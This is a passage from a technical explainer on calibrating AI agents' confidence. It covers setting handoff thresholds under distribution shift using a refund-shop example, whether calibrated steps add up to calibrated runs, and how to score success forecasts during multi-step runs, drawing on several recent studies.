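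- Blurry photos rise from 200 to 500 in every 1,000 claims, but each kind of photo is as reliable as before.
- Fraudulent claims triple from 100 to 300, while honest and dishonest customers each send the same mix of photos as before.
- The shop stops refunding scratched packaging, which was the complaint in 80 of the genuine claims with clear photos.

| Situation | Coverage | Selective risk | ECE | Failure AUROC | Total cost |
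|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 80% | 1.0% | 0 | 0.90 | $6,000 |
| More blurry photos | 50% | 1.0% | 0 | 0.81 | $7,500 |
| Three times the fraud | 64% | 3.8% | 0.13 | 0.90 | $15,600 |
| New returns policy | 80% | 11.0% | 0.08 | 0.69 | $46,000 |

An evaluator who watched only AUROC would worry about the blurry photos and miss the rise in fraud. The photos do little harm, because the shop pays for more reviews but the confidence values and the threshold are still right. AUROC falls anyway, because it depends on the mix of cases. When fraud triples, AUROC doesn't change, because it compares the scores of genuine claims with those of fraudulent ones, and neither group's scores have changed. Yet the shop now loses more than the $10,000 it would cost to review every claim.

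A shop that knows the new fraud rate can correct the scores without labelling a single claim:

new odds = old odds × (new ratio of genuine to fraudulent claims) / (old ratio)

The ratio has fallen from 9 to about 2.33, so the shop multiplies the odds by 0.26. A confidence of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1, becomes 0.9625, which is exactly the new accuracy for claims with clear photos. The other score drops from 0.54 to 0.23. Both are now below 0.98, so every claim goes to a human and the cost falls to $10,000. The correction assumes that claims of each kind look the same as before, so it stops working if fraudsters learn to take clear photos.

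The new policy changes neither the photos nor the scores, so software that monitors only those would not detect the problem. Staff who review the handed-over claims would also miss it, because they would find 46% of them wrong, as before. By contrast, they would notice the extra fraud, which raises that figure to 77%. To detect the policy problem, the shop has to audit accepted claims or realise that the new policy makes its old labels out of date.

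### When a change in inputs does harm

The blurry photos were harmless partly because the agent's confidence matched its accuracy on each kind of claim. The earlier agent gave 0.95 to both damaged parcels, where it was right 100% of the time, and late ones, where it was right 90% of the time. It was calibrated only because the two were equally common. If late parcels rise to 80% of orders, its accuracy drops to 92% while its confidence stays at 0.95. The agent already had this grouping loss, and the new mix turns it into calibration error.

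Selective risk can also rise when every confidence value is right. Suppose half the accepted cases score 0.99 and half score 0.91, so 5% of them are wrong. If the mix shifts to 10% and 90%, the error rate rises to 8.2%. That is too high for a shop that set its threshold to keep errors below 6%. But if the shop chose a threshold of 0.9 by comparing the cost of errors with the cost of review, it doesn't need to change the threshold, because accepting each of these cases is still cheaper than reviewing it.

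This probably helps explain why a single threshold broke a 10% error limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed, as the last section mentioned. Salem and colleagues had grouped questions by difficulty using the same score as for the threshold, so the failure could have been an artifact of the grouping. But it persisted when they repeated the test with difficulty estimates from another model. The shift doesn't account for all of the 47%, because a single threshold still exceeded the limit in 9–11% of trials on the same set of science questions when the mix didn't change.

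### Satellite images under cloud

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues showed that temperature scaling fitted on ordinary data often fails after even a moderate shift in the data. In 2020, Kamath, Jia and Liang found that question-answering models were overconfident on unfamiliar domains, so abstaining when the model's probability was low let through too many errors.

Rabanser and Papernot damaged small photographs with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. As the damage became more severe, the classifier's accuracy at each coverage fell further below that of a perfect ranking. They also found a shortfall on Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital system than the training images. Excess AURC measures this shortfall, but it can grow just because the model makes more errors, so further arithmetic is needed to tell whether the ranking itself got worse.

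In a larger experiment, *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. They trained a small classifier on each, using four collections of satellite and aerial images, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. The first two rows of the table give their averages for cloud. The last two rows follow from the accuracy alone. For accuracy a, a random ranking has an excess AURC of about −a ln a, and handing over a tenth of the cases can raise accuracy by at most a/9.

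| | No cloud | Cloud, level 3 | Cloud, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Excess AURC | 0.038 | 0.187 | 0.201 |
| Excess AURC of a random ranking | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Largest possible gain from handing over 10% | 9.3 points | 3.8 points | 1.7 points |

The excess AURC rises from about a quarter of the random value to half, then to about 70%, so the ranking did get worse. These ratios are rough because they come from applying the formula to averages over encoders and datasets.

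Lehmann and colleagues also report that the gain in accuracy from handing over the least confident 10% of images shrank to zero as the damage increased. This is only limited evidence that the confidence ranking got worse, because low accuracy also limits the gain. When a classifier is right on 15% of images, even a perfect ranking would raise accuracy only to 16.7%. For four encoders, though, the gain turned slightly negative under cloud or sensor noise. Low accuracy alone can't explain that, because a negative gain means these encoders were more accurate on the images they handed over than on the rest.

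Under heavy cloud, an operator would want to hand over almost every image rather than keep handing over 10%. A fixed threshold would do that if confidence fell along with accuracy, but confidence didn't fall nearly enough. ECE averaged below 0.04 on clean images and ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 across encoders at the highest cloud level, with almost every model overconfident. Under corruption, models were wrong with confidence above 0.9 on an average of at least 9.9% of test images, and a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted all of those errors.

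Temperature scaling didn't help. The researchers fitted the temperature on 400 clean images from each dataset, as an operator would have to before the weather changed. For encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, the ECE at cloud level 3 was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Averaging five classifiers helped somewhat. A Gaussian process, a classifier that represents its own uncertainty, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but raised the ECE on clean images from about 0.036 to 0.108.

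Lehmann and colleagues suggest that confidence stays high because some encoders' representations change little when images are corrupted. Encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images changed their representations less under corruption than those pretrained on everyday photographs, but they lost just as much accuracy. If the classifier on top receives nearly the same numbers as before, its confidence should stay about the same. The evidence is a correlation across 15 encoders, and Panopticon is an exception. Its representations changed little, yet it was the least overconfident of the 15.

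Testing only on clean images would have been a poor way to choose among these encoders. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07 between calibration on clean images and calibration at cloud level 3. It was 0.72 between cloud levels 3 and 5, so a test under moderate cloud helps predict how the encoders will rank under heavy cloud. Such a test is less useful for predicting calibration under other kinds of damage. Swin-Tiny, for example, had the lowest ECE at cloud level 3, at 0.09, but was only average under motion blur.

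Some models stay calibrated when image quality drops. Another encoder, ViT-L/16, had an ECE of 0.04 under level 3 motion blur, about the average for clean images.

### A city the model has never seen

Mittal, Yeh and Ukkusuri (2026), in *ShadowTransfer*, studied real change instead of artificial cloud, using aerial photographs of Chicago, Miami and Phoenix with shadows marked by hand. They trained shadow-detection networks on two of the cities and tested them on the third. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the test city, using the same number of images.

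On true shadow pixels, AURC was on average 0.136 higher for the software that was new to the city. On true background pixels, the difference was 0.006. The 0.136 increase reflects many more missed shadows, not worse ranking. The researchers used the predicted probability of shadow as the confidence on shadow pixels, and the software misses a shadow pixel when that probability is below 0.5, so every miss ranks below every shadow pixel it detects.

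That is already a problem for handoffs, because someone using the software sees only its confidence in the predicted class, not which pixels are truly shadow. If the probability of shadow on a true shadow pixel drops from 0.9 to 0.6, a human may get to check it. If it drops to 0.1, the software labels the pixel background with a confidence of 0.9, and a threshold of 0.9 accepts the mistake. Even on the shadow pixels that the software still found, confidence fell by an average of 0.85 in log odds, enough to turn 0.9 into 0.79.

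Mittal and colleagues also calculated a version of AURC that scores each prediction by its cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class, instead of as right or wrong. This version rose by 0.315, 2.3 times as much as ordinary AURC, and they conclude that ordinary AURC reveals less than half of the degradation. Ordinary AURC does miss changes in confidence that leave the order of the cases intact, but the ratio means little because the two measures have different units. The ratio would be 3.3 with base-2 logarithms instead of natural ones.

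### Keeping the coverage instead of the threshold

An operator can fix the share of cases to accept, or coverage, instead of a confidence value. Mittal and colleagues chose a coverage level on the two training cities and used it in the third without any labels from that city. The error rate on shadow pixels fell in all nine combinations of network and city, by 0.199 on average. They note that the ordering of the pixels guarantees a fall, so only its size is informative. This error rate covers only true shadow pixels, so it doesn't show how well a rule for all pixels would transfer.

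Fixed coverage works well when every score moves but the cases keep their order and stay equally hard. It is dangerous when the cases get harder. If 500 of every 1,000 claims had blurry photos, accepting 80% of all claims would mean accepting 300 with blurry photos. Selective risk would be about 18%, compared with 1% at the fixed threshold.

### Moving a threshold from easy questions to hard ones

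In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) set thresholds for language models that, like JEV, judge which of two AI-written answers is better. They had the judge compare each pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the probabilities. This lowers the confidence of a judge that prefers whichever answer comes first. They then chose the threshold that accepted the most pairs while keeping errors among the accepted pairs below 10%.

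On three benchmarks, they set the threshold on a random half of the pairs and tested it on the other half, repeating this 1,000 times. The average error rate among accepted pairs was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge and benchmark. The coverage needed to achieve this varied enormously, as the results for one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, show:

| Benchmark | Errors if the judge decides every pair | Coverage at the 10% limit |
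|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 10.6% | 98% |
| Chatbot Arena | 20.8% | 55% |
| MT-Bench | 21.6% | 50% |

These figures suggest that if an operator set the threshold on RewardBench and used it on MT-Bench, the error rate could approach 21.6%, twice the limit. A threshold loose enough to accept 98% of the easier pairs would probably accept most of the harder ones too. The MT-Bench threshold would probably be safe on RewardBench but send humans many pairs that the judge gets right. Badshah and colleagues warn that changing the benchmark or prompt may weaken the guarantee.

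Their method is designed to use almost the whole error allowance, which leaves no margin for harder cases. More cautious thresholds leave some margin. For the model Qwen3-4B, Salem and colleagues got a coverage of 85% and an error rate of 7.0% with a single threshold on a set of science questions. Setting thresholds by difficulty reduced coverage to 48% and the error rate to 1.8%. Errors could then become five times as common without breaking the 10% limit, but humans would have to answer more than three times as many questions as with the single threshold.

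Setting a new threshold may not help, because there may be none that works on the harder cases. On MMLU-Pro, the harder benchmark in their study, Salem and colleagues had to raise the error limit from 10% to 30% before the models answered enough questions to compare methods. In the refund shop, 11% of the claims scoring 0.99 are wrong after the policy change, so the shop can't keep errors below 2% at any threshold unless it hands every claim to a person.

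Adding information to the rule can work when moving the threshold can't. If the shop sends every claim about scratched packaging to a human, the agent accepts 720 claims and gets 8 wrong, which brings the selective risk back to 1.1%. The shop needs a way to recognise those claims, but no new labels.

In other cases, refitting is enough. Salem and colleagues report that recalibration restored their error limits after the prompts changed. Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing handoffs on changes in a model's internal representations instead of its confidence. Existing detectors of unfamiliar inputs use such changes, but Lehmann and colleagues leave open whether these detectors would improve calibration.

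### How to test a threshold for shift

The usual random split can't answer the question, because it puts near-identical cases on both sides. An evaluator has to hold out whole conditions. For the refund agent, that could mean the following tests:

| What changes | Cases for setting the threshold | Cases for testing it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Clothing, books and toys | Electronics |
| Tool | Orders checked with the old parcel-tracking service | Orders checked with its replacement |
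| Model version | Answers from the current model | Answers from the new model to the same claims |
| Time period | January to June | July to September |

If the developers also trained or recalibrated the agent on this data, they have to leave the test condition out of those steps too. Otherwise the agent has already learned from the cases that are supposed to be new. The evaluator can repeat the test with each domain held out in turn, as Mittal and colleagues did with cities. If the conditions are time periods, the test cases should always come later than the others, as they will in use.

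The evaluator then keeps the threshold fixed and reports coverage and selective risk separately for each condition, with an upper confidence limit on the risk. Both numbers are necessary because selective risk alone doesn't show how much work is left for staff. If the threshold accepts only 5% of electronics claims and the model gets them all right, staff must still handle the other 95%.

Two comparisons help to interpret the results. The first tests the same threshold on random unseen cases from the old conditions, because the 9–11% of failures that occur without any shift would otherwise look like damage from the shift. The second fits a new threshold on labelled cases from the new condition and tests it on further cases from that condition. If the new threshold does well and the old one doesn't, the old threshold was the problem. If both do badly, either the model is too inaccurate under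 the new condition or its confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

Thousands of test cases from one new domain still count as only one example of a new domain. Mittal and colleagues had three cities and found that retraining with a different random seed could change the result. They compared software new to a city with software trained on it, and measured the gap between the two in how well predicted shadows overlapped true ones. This gap averaged about 6 percentage points, and its standard deviation across three seeds ranged from 0.2 to 4.3 points, depending on the network and the city. Before testing whether varied colours and lighting in training would help, they decided to count a gap as changed only if it moved by more than twice that deviation. In the test, six of the nine gaps stayed within that limit.

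The last step is to measure how many new labels it takes to get back within the limit. The evaluator can refit the threshold with 50, 100, 200 and 400 labelled cases from the new condition, and check the risk and coverage each time on other cases from that condition. If coverage stays close to zero however many labels the evaluator uses, a new threshold won't be enough and the developers have to change the model.

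How developers use those labels matters as much as how many they have. In the shadow experiments, about 110 labelled images from the new city were enough to recover most of the lost overlap when the researchers retrained the right part of the network. Retraining the decoder, which turns the internal representation into a shadow map, typically recovered 69% of the lost overlap for one network but only 12% for another. Retraining the second network's encoder instead recovered 86%. Adding images from the old cities helped far less, since increasing them from 225 to 900 narrowed the average gap only from 6.5 to 5.5 points.

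These experiments all test single decisions about images or multiple-choice questions. An agent that looks up an order, reads a policy and issues a payment can encounter new conditions at any step, so its tests should include changes to each tool it depends on.

Testing beforehand can't cover changes that nobody expects, so the shop also needs audits while the agent is in use. Suppose staff check 42 accepted claims and raise an alarm if they find two or more errors. Under the new returns policy, where 11% of accepted claims are wrong, they would raise the alarm about 95% of the time. If nothing had changed, they would raise it about 7% of the time. The rise in fraud pushes selective risk only to 3.8%, so the audit would detect it slightly less than half the time.

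## Why do calibrated steps not add up to a calibrated run?

The tests so far score one decision at a time, but an agent may take 20 steps to settle order 1182, and the shop needs to know how likely the whole run is to succeed. A common shortcut is to multiply the confidence values of the steps. If every step has a 95% chance of being right, this gives 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The calculation assumes that:

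- the run succeeds exactly when every step is right, so the agent can neither skip a step nor repair a mistake
- a mistake at one step makes mistakes at other steps neither more nor less likely
- each step is as accurate in a long run as it was when developers measured it
- the confidence values match those accuracies.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the shortcut of multiplying per-step success rates on 19 language models. The models worked through subtasks on simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a value. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when it got them one at a time, which predicts a success rate of about 35% on chains of 20, but it passed 72.7% of those chains. Across all 19 models, excluding two chains that no model passed, multiplication predicted a success rate of 41.4%, and the observed rate was 74.4%.

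Part of the gap comes from the grading. A chain's grade depends on the last subtask and the earlier results that subtask needs, so an agent can pass without completing every subtask. Wan and colleagues suggest that successes within a chain are also correlated, because a model that handles the early subtasks tends to handle the rest. Their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Two kinds of calibration

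Lin and colleagues define calibration separately for steps and for runs:

step calibration: Pr(step t is correct | its confidence is p) = p

run calibration: Pr(the run succeeds | the forecast at step t is r) = r, for every t

Run calibration has to hold separately at each step number, counting only the runs that reach that step. Otherwise, forecasts too low at step 1 could cancel out forecasts too high at step 20.

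Step calibration doesn't guarantee run calibration. Suppose a run succeeds only if both of its steps succeed, and a single coin flip decides both steps. If both succeed on heads and fail on tails, an agent that gives each step a confidence of 0.5 is calibrated on each step. Multiplying the two confidences gives 0.25 for the run, but half the runs succeed. If instead the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the steps are still calibrated and the product is still 0.25, but no run succeeds.

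With 20 steps that are each right 95% of the time, the true success rate of the whole run can be anything from 0% to 95%. It is 0% if every run contains exactly one mistake, and 95% if all the mistakes fall in the same 5% of runs.

### How dependence changes the product

For two steps with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the exact formula is

Pr(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. It is 1 in the first coin example and −1 in the second.

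Suppose the refund agent looks up the right order in 900 of 1,000 runs. It then calculates the refund correctly 99% of the time after a correct lookup, but only 10% of the time after a wrong one. The calculation is therefore right in 891 + 10 = 901 runs. Multiplying the two accuracies gives 0.9 × 0.901, or about 0.811, but the proportion of runs with both steps right is 0.891. The correlation between the two steps being right is 0.89, and the second term of the formula accounts for the difference of 0.08.

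The chain rule of probability gives the right answer without a correlation term. Let q_t be the probability that step t is right, given that all earlier steps were right. Then

Pr(all steps right) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

In this example, the probability that the whole run succeeds is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. Multiplying the steps' ordinary accuracies gives too low a result because the 0.901 figure also includes mistakes made after a wrong lookup, when the run has already failed.

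*Beyond pass@1* (2026) concludes the opposite, that positively correlated errors push success below the product. Its formula caps the success rate in the first coin example at about 29%, but half of those runs succeed. Mistakes that cause further mistakes do lower the accuracy of later steps, but accuracy measured on complete runs already reflects that drop.

The product of the step confidences can be wrong even if the agent lowers its confidence after a wrong lookup. Suppose it gives the second step a confidence of 0.99 after a correct lookup and 0.10 after a wrong one, and both steps are calibrated. For the 900 runs with a correct lookup, the product is 0.891, but 99% of them succeed. For the other 100 runs, the product is 0.09, but none succeed.

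Steps can also be dependent because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all orders are easy, with every step right, and half are hard, with each step right 90% of the time. Average step accuracy is 95%, and the steps are independent within each kind of order. Over 20 steps, all the easy runs and 12% of the hard ones succeed, so the overall success rate is 56%, not the 36% predicted by treating every step as independent and 95% accurate.

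When a set of tasks mixes easy and hard ones, it is difficult to infer from success rates how risk changes during a run. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that agents face a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. He later concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same success-rate curve as a falling risk. Running each task several times helps distinguish the two explanations, because differences in difficulty make runs of the same task succeed or fail together.

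### How far off can the product be?

Lin and colleagues limit the error of the product by adding up the gaps between each step's conditional accuracy q and its ordinary accuracy p:

|Pr(all steps right) − p₁p₂…p_T| ≤ Σ |q_k − p_k|, for k from 2 to T

In the lookup example, the bound is 0.99 − 0.901 = 0.089, and the actual error is 0.080. Each gap has an exact formula:

q_k − p_k = ρ_k × √(p_k(1 − p_k)) × √((1 − R) / R)

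Here R is the probability that all steps before k were right, and ρ_k is the correlation between that event and step k being right.

The last factor makes the bound weaker over long runs. It grows from 1/3 when 90% of runs are still free of mistakes to 1 at 50% and 3 at 10%, so the same correlation produces a larger gap. The bound also adds the gaps at full size, whereas the exact error multiplies each one by the probabilities of the other steps, which are usually below 1. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, a constant correlation of about 0.13 pushes the bound above 1 by step 20. The error cannot exceed 1, so the bound is then uninformative.

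Lin and colleagues measured the dependence in a real agent loop by running Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on ALFWorld, a simulated household with a limit of 50 steps per task. A built-in planner calculates how many actions remain to the goal, and they counted a step as correct if it did not increase that number.

| Steps | Product of step accuracies | Share of runs with no wrong step | Difference | Bound |
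|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.490 | 0.622 | 0.132 | 0.233 |
| 50 | 0.139 | 0.274 | 0.135 | 0.757 |

The shares appear to cover only runs that lasted that long, since 61% of all 512 runs contained no wrong step. The product is too low at both lengths, as expected under positive dependence, and at 50 steps it is half the true share. The difference between the product and the true share hardly changes from one row to the other, while the bound more than triples.

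The 512 runs covered 134 games, with about four attempts at each, so the researchers could compare attempts at the same game. The correlation between a step and the steps before it was 0.079 over all runs but 0.035 among attempts at the same game. More than half of the measured dependence therefore seems to come from some games being harder than others.

The chance of at least one mistake in a run is at most the sum of the steps' error rates, however the errors at different steps are related. If the shop hands a human every step with a confidence below 0.98 and the scores are calibrated, each accepted step can be wrong up to 2% of the time, and up to 40% of 20-step runs could contain a mistake. To guarantee that at least 98% of runs contain no mistakes, the shop would need an error rate of at most 0.1% per step. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 independently sampled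 steps without an error.

### Overconfidence compounds

Dependence between steps usually makes the product of their confidences too low, but overconfidence in each step makes it too high. An agent that reports 0.99 for steps that are right 95% of the time is off by 0.04 on each. Over 20 independent steps, the product is 0.82, while the true success rate is 0.36.

Lin and colleagues measured both effects by giving Qwen2.5-32B chains of four unrelated questions. A chain succeeded only if all four answers were right. They ran 150 chains with the four questions in one conversation and 150 with each question in its own. The model's average confidence was between 0.90 and 0.98, but it got only 73–79% of the questions right.

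| Questions | Conversation | Step ECE | Chains that succeeded | Run ECE of the product | Run ECE of a trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Shared | 0.175 | 42.0% | 0.420 | 0.145 |
| Maths | Separate | 0.184 | 38.0% | 0.528 | 0.039 |
| Trivia | Shared | 0.159 | 29.3% | 0.361 | 0.132 |
| Trivia | Separate | 0.203 | 28.7% | 0.466 | 0.175 |

Multiplying the confidence values more than doubled the calibration error in every condition. For maths questions in a shared conversation, the product of the confidence values averaged 0.840, while the product of the true step accuracies was 0.372, so overconfidence added 0.468. The true success rate was 0.420, so dependence between steps raised it by only 0.048, which offset a small part of the overconfidence.

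The trained predictor, a logistic regression, used summaries of the four confidence values, such as their mean and minimum. It did not model dependence between steps, yet it removed more than 60% of the error in every condition. This supports the conclusion that the main problem was overconfidence at each step. But the experiment was designed to limit dependence, since no question required the answer to an earlier one. Only one of the four conditions showed a clear correlation between errors, and it was small (0.089, with a 95% interval of 0.023–0.159).

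On ALFWorld, where each action changes what the agent can do next, dependence between steps alone shifted the product by 0.13. The two effects can cancel, so a product that matches the success rate on one task may not match it on another.

Even step accuracies measured on real cases can be too high for longer runs if the cases were short. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao doubled the number of steps requested. Accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared, was lower in the longer version every time. The longer lists of data in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the drop.

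Some evaluators summarise the confidence of the steps without multiplying. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) tried three such summaries for a standard agent on ALFWorld. The run ECE was 0.306 using the last step's confidence, 0.286 using the average and 0.255 using the minimum. The minimum did best, but it can overstate a run's chance of success even when the steps are calibrated. If one mistake ruins a run, the success rate can't exceed the accuracy of the weakest step, and it equals that accuracy only if every other mistake happens in runs where the weakest step also fails.

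### What counts as a correct step?

All of these products assume that a run succeeds exactly when every step is correct. Whether that holds depends on how the evaluator labels the steps.

The most obvious way to label a step is by whether it achieved its local goal. Suppose the refund agent opens order 1128 by mistake, sees the wrong name and then opens 1182. The first step was wrong, but the run can still succeed. If each of 20 steps independently goes wrong 5% of the time and the agent repairs 80% of its mistakes, only 1% of steps do lasting damage. The run then succeeds 82% of the time, whereas multiplying the 20 step success rates gives 36%.

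*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models this process with separate rates for making an error, recovering from it and failing because of it. In that model, success over long runs depends mainly on the recovery rate. The paper also cites an analysis of 2,518 runs in which agents seldom noticed their errors and often could not recover after a single one, so a repair rate of 80% may be too high.

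A run can also fail even when every step achieves its local goal. For example, the agent might correctly issue a $5 voucher, but doing so closes the order and makes the full refund impossible.

Both exceptions occurred on ALFWorld. The published rates imply that about 20 of the 201 runs with a wrong step still succeeded, and about 70 of the 311 runs without one failed. Looking into the same cupboard repeatedly doesn't increase the distance to the goal, but it can use up all 50 steps.

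The choice of label also changes the measured dependence. The within-game correlation was 0.035 when any step that didn't increase the distance to the goal counted as correct, and 0.395 when only steps that reduced it counted. For a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.021 (not clearly different from zero) and 0.265.

Lin and colleagues describe another label, under which a step is correct if the run can still succeed after it. Opening the wrong order counts as correct because the agent can go back, but issuing the voucher counts as wrong. A run that can still succeed after its last step has already succeeded, so a run succeeds exactly when every step is correct, even if the agent makes mistakes and repairs them.

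This label solves the second coin example. No run can succeed after the first step, so a calibrated agent must give that step a confidence of 0, and the product is correctly 0. The label does not solve the first coin example, where each step still has a calibrated confidence of 0.5, the product is still 0.25 and half the runs still succeed. Lin and colleagues' conclusion that the label removes the composition problem is therefore too strong. The new label makes the chain rule valid for runs with repairs, but the rule still requires multiplying conditional probabilities.

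The label also can't be observed while the agent is working, because nobody can see whether a successful continuation exists. In a simulator, an evaluator can restart the agent from the same point many times and count how often it succeeds, but a shop can't repeat a real refund this way. The success rate from those restarts also already estimates the chance that the run will succeed, which is what the shop wanted to calculate from the steps.

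*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) compares the confidence at each step with the outcome of the whole run, rather than labelling each step as correct or incorrect. Hathidara calls local correctness "ill-defined" because long tasks often have many valid solutions, so several actions may be correct at the same point. An evaluator needs only the confidences and run outcomes to test run calibration. But 500 runs of 20 steps provide only 500 independent outcomes, not 10,000, because all the forecasts in a run share the same outcome.

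## How should confidence be scored while an agent is still working?

Suppose the refund agent forecasts its chance of success at step 1, and again at step 10 if the run is still going, and always says 65%. Out of 100 runs, 60 finish before step 10, and 59 of those succeed. The other 40 reach step 10, and 16 of those succeed. The agent has made 140 forecasts, and 91 of them, exactly 65%, come from successful runs.

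Taken together, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But at step 1 the agent is underconfident by 0.10, because 75% of all runs succeed, and at step 10 it is overconfident by 0.25, because only 40% of the remaining runs do. A shop that hands over any run with less than a 50% chance of success would want a human to take all 40 runs that reach step 10, but with these forecasts it would hand over none of them.

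### Scoring forecasts against the final outcome

Lin and colleagues call the pooled measure the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, or TC-ECE. The evaluator chooses checkpoints by a rule that doesn't depend on the forecasts, such as every step or every tenth step. Each forecast gets the outcome of its run, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the rest of the calculation matches ordinary ECE. The run-level ECE that Zhang and colleagues used reduces each run to one number, so it can't show when in a run the agent was wrong.

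TC-ECE can't show that either, because it pools all the steps. Lin and colleagues therefore also recommend measuring the ECE at each step number and the signed gap, which is the mean forecast at a step minus the success rate of the runs that reach it. A positive gap means overconfidence. The signed gap needs fewer runs than ECE because it compares two averages instead of splitting the forecasts into ten bins.

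As with single answers, calibration alone doesn't make a forecast informative, so Lin and colleagues also report the Brier score over all checkpoints. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, generalise this to a family of scores that add up a penalty or reward at every step, with weights the evaluator chooses. They prove that if the evaluator fixes the weights in advance, an agent gets the best expected total only by reporting its true chance of success at every step.

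### Errors that cancel

Lin and colleagues tested TC-ECE on 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Their agent, built on the open model Qwen2.5-32B, had at most six steps to answer each question. At each step it could search for an article or give its final answer, and it also stated the probability that its final answer would be right. It answered 65.7% of the questions correctly, and its 954 forecasts had a TC-ECE of 0.125.

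| Step | Signed gap | Signed gap after recalibration | Mean forecast | Success rate | Runs that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.166 | −0.072 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 300 |
| 2 | −0.025 | −0.027 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 299 |
| 3 | +0.163 | +0.014 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 256 |
| 4 | +0.278 | +0.263 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 55 |
| 5 | +0.283 | +0.316 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 29 |
| 6 | +0.320 | +0.414 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 15 |

Averaged over all 954 forecasts, the signed gap is only about +0.01, because underconfidence at the start offsets overconfidence later. The later forecasts are overconfident because they fall more slowly than the success rate. The mean forecast drops from 0.84 to 0.45 between steps 3 and 6, but most of the successful runs have already finished, and an agent still searching at step 5 is usually struggling.

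Recalibration made the pooled error small but left larger gaps at individual steps. Lin and colleagues fitted one isotonic correction to the forecasts from all steps, which cut the TC-ECE to 0.028. The gap at step 1 more than halved, but the overconfidence at step 4 hardly changed, and at steps 5 and 6 it grew. A single correction gives a forecast of 0.6 the same new value at step 1 as at step 5, although the forecast's error differs between those steps. After recalibration, the mean absolute gap in the table, weighted by number of forecasts, is 0.066, more than twice the TC-ECE.

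ECE by step number would not have exposed the pattern. The worst step had an ECE of 0.289, which is 2.3 times the pooled value. But when Lin and colleagues simulated forecasts that were perfectly calibrated at every step, the worst step's ECE was still a median of 2.2 times the pooled value, because steps with few runs produce large gaps by chance. They also excluded steps with fewer than 30 forecasts from this comparison, which removed steps 5 and 6, where the signed gaps are largest.

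Because all forecasts in a run share one outcome, the researchers resampled whole runs to calculate a 95% interval for the TC-ECE. They drew 300 runs at random with replacement, kept every forecast from each, recalculated the TC-ECE, and repeated this 2,000 times. The interval was 0.102–0.165. Drawing single forecasts would have made the interval slightly too narrow, and this error grows with the length of the runs. Resampling whole runs also confirmed that the gap changes direction, from −0.096 over steps 1 and 2 (interval −0.149 to −0.041) to +0.286 over steps 4 to 6 (0.144 to 0.415).

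Any correction fitted to the data has to be refitted in every resample. Refitting raised the upper end of the interval for the recalibrated TC-ECE from 0.076 to 0.133, so even the pooled improvement is less certain than it looks from the figure of 0.028.

### Other models and longer runs

Not every model starts out underconfident. On the same questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident at every step, by 0.245 early in the run and by 0.608 late, although the late figure comes from only 13 forecasts. It was right more often, 71.7% of the time, but its TC-ECE was twice as high, at 0.248.

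Lin and colleagues used ALFWorld, which has a 50-step limit, to compare two open models' forecasts of success with the models' confidence in each action.

| Signed gap | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Success forecast, steps 1–10 | −0.117 | +0.301 |
| Success forecast, steps 41–50 | +0.420 | +0.832 |
| Step confidence, steps 1–10 | −0.225 | −0.107 |
| Step confidence, steps 41–50 | −0.311 | −0.133 |

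Late in a run, both agents had too little confidence in their next action and far too much in the run as a whole. An operator who checked only the step confidence would conclude that the agent was cautious. But part of the underconfidence may come from the lenient label, which counted a step as correct if it didn't take the agent further from the goal. Llama's steps met that standard 96% of the time. The same step confidence could be too high under a stricter label.

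A useful warning has to come well before the end of a run. In runs that contained a wrong step, the first wrong step came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama. Confidence in that step averaged about 0.85 for both models. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) instead looked for the step that settled the failure, by running many continuations from points along each of 47 coding runs. That step came a median of 28% of the way through the run and was never the last step.

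In web research, stated confidence becomes informative much later than that. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked five open models to state their confidence at every step as they searched the web for answers to hard questions. The average AUROC was 0.60 halfway through a run and 0.85 at the end. The researchers attribute the difference largely to changes of direction, since low confidence in one line of search means little if the agent then abandons it. Agents on coding tasks changed direction less often, and their halfway confidence was more informative.

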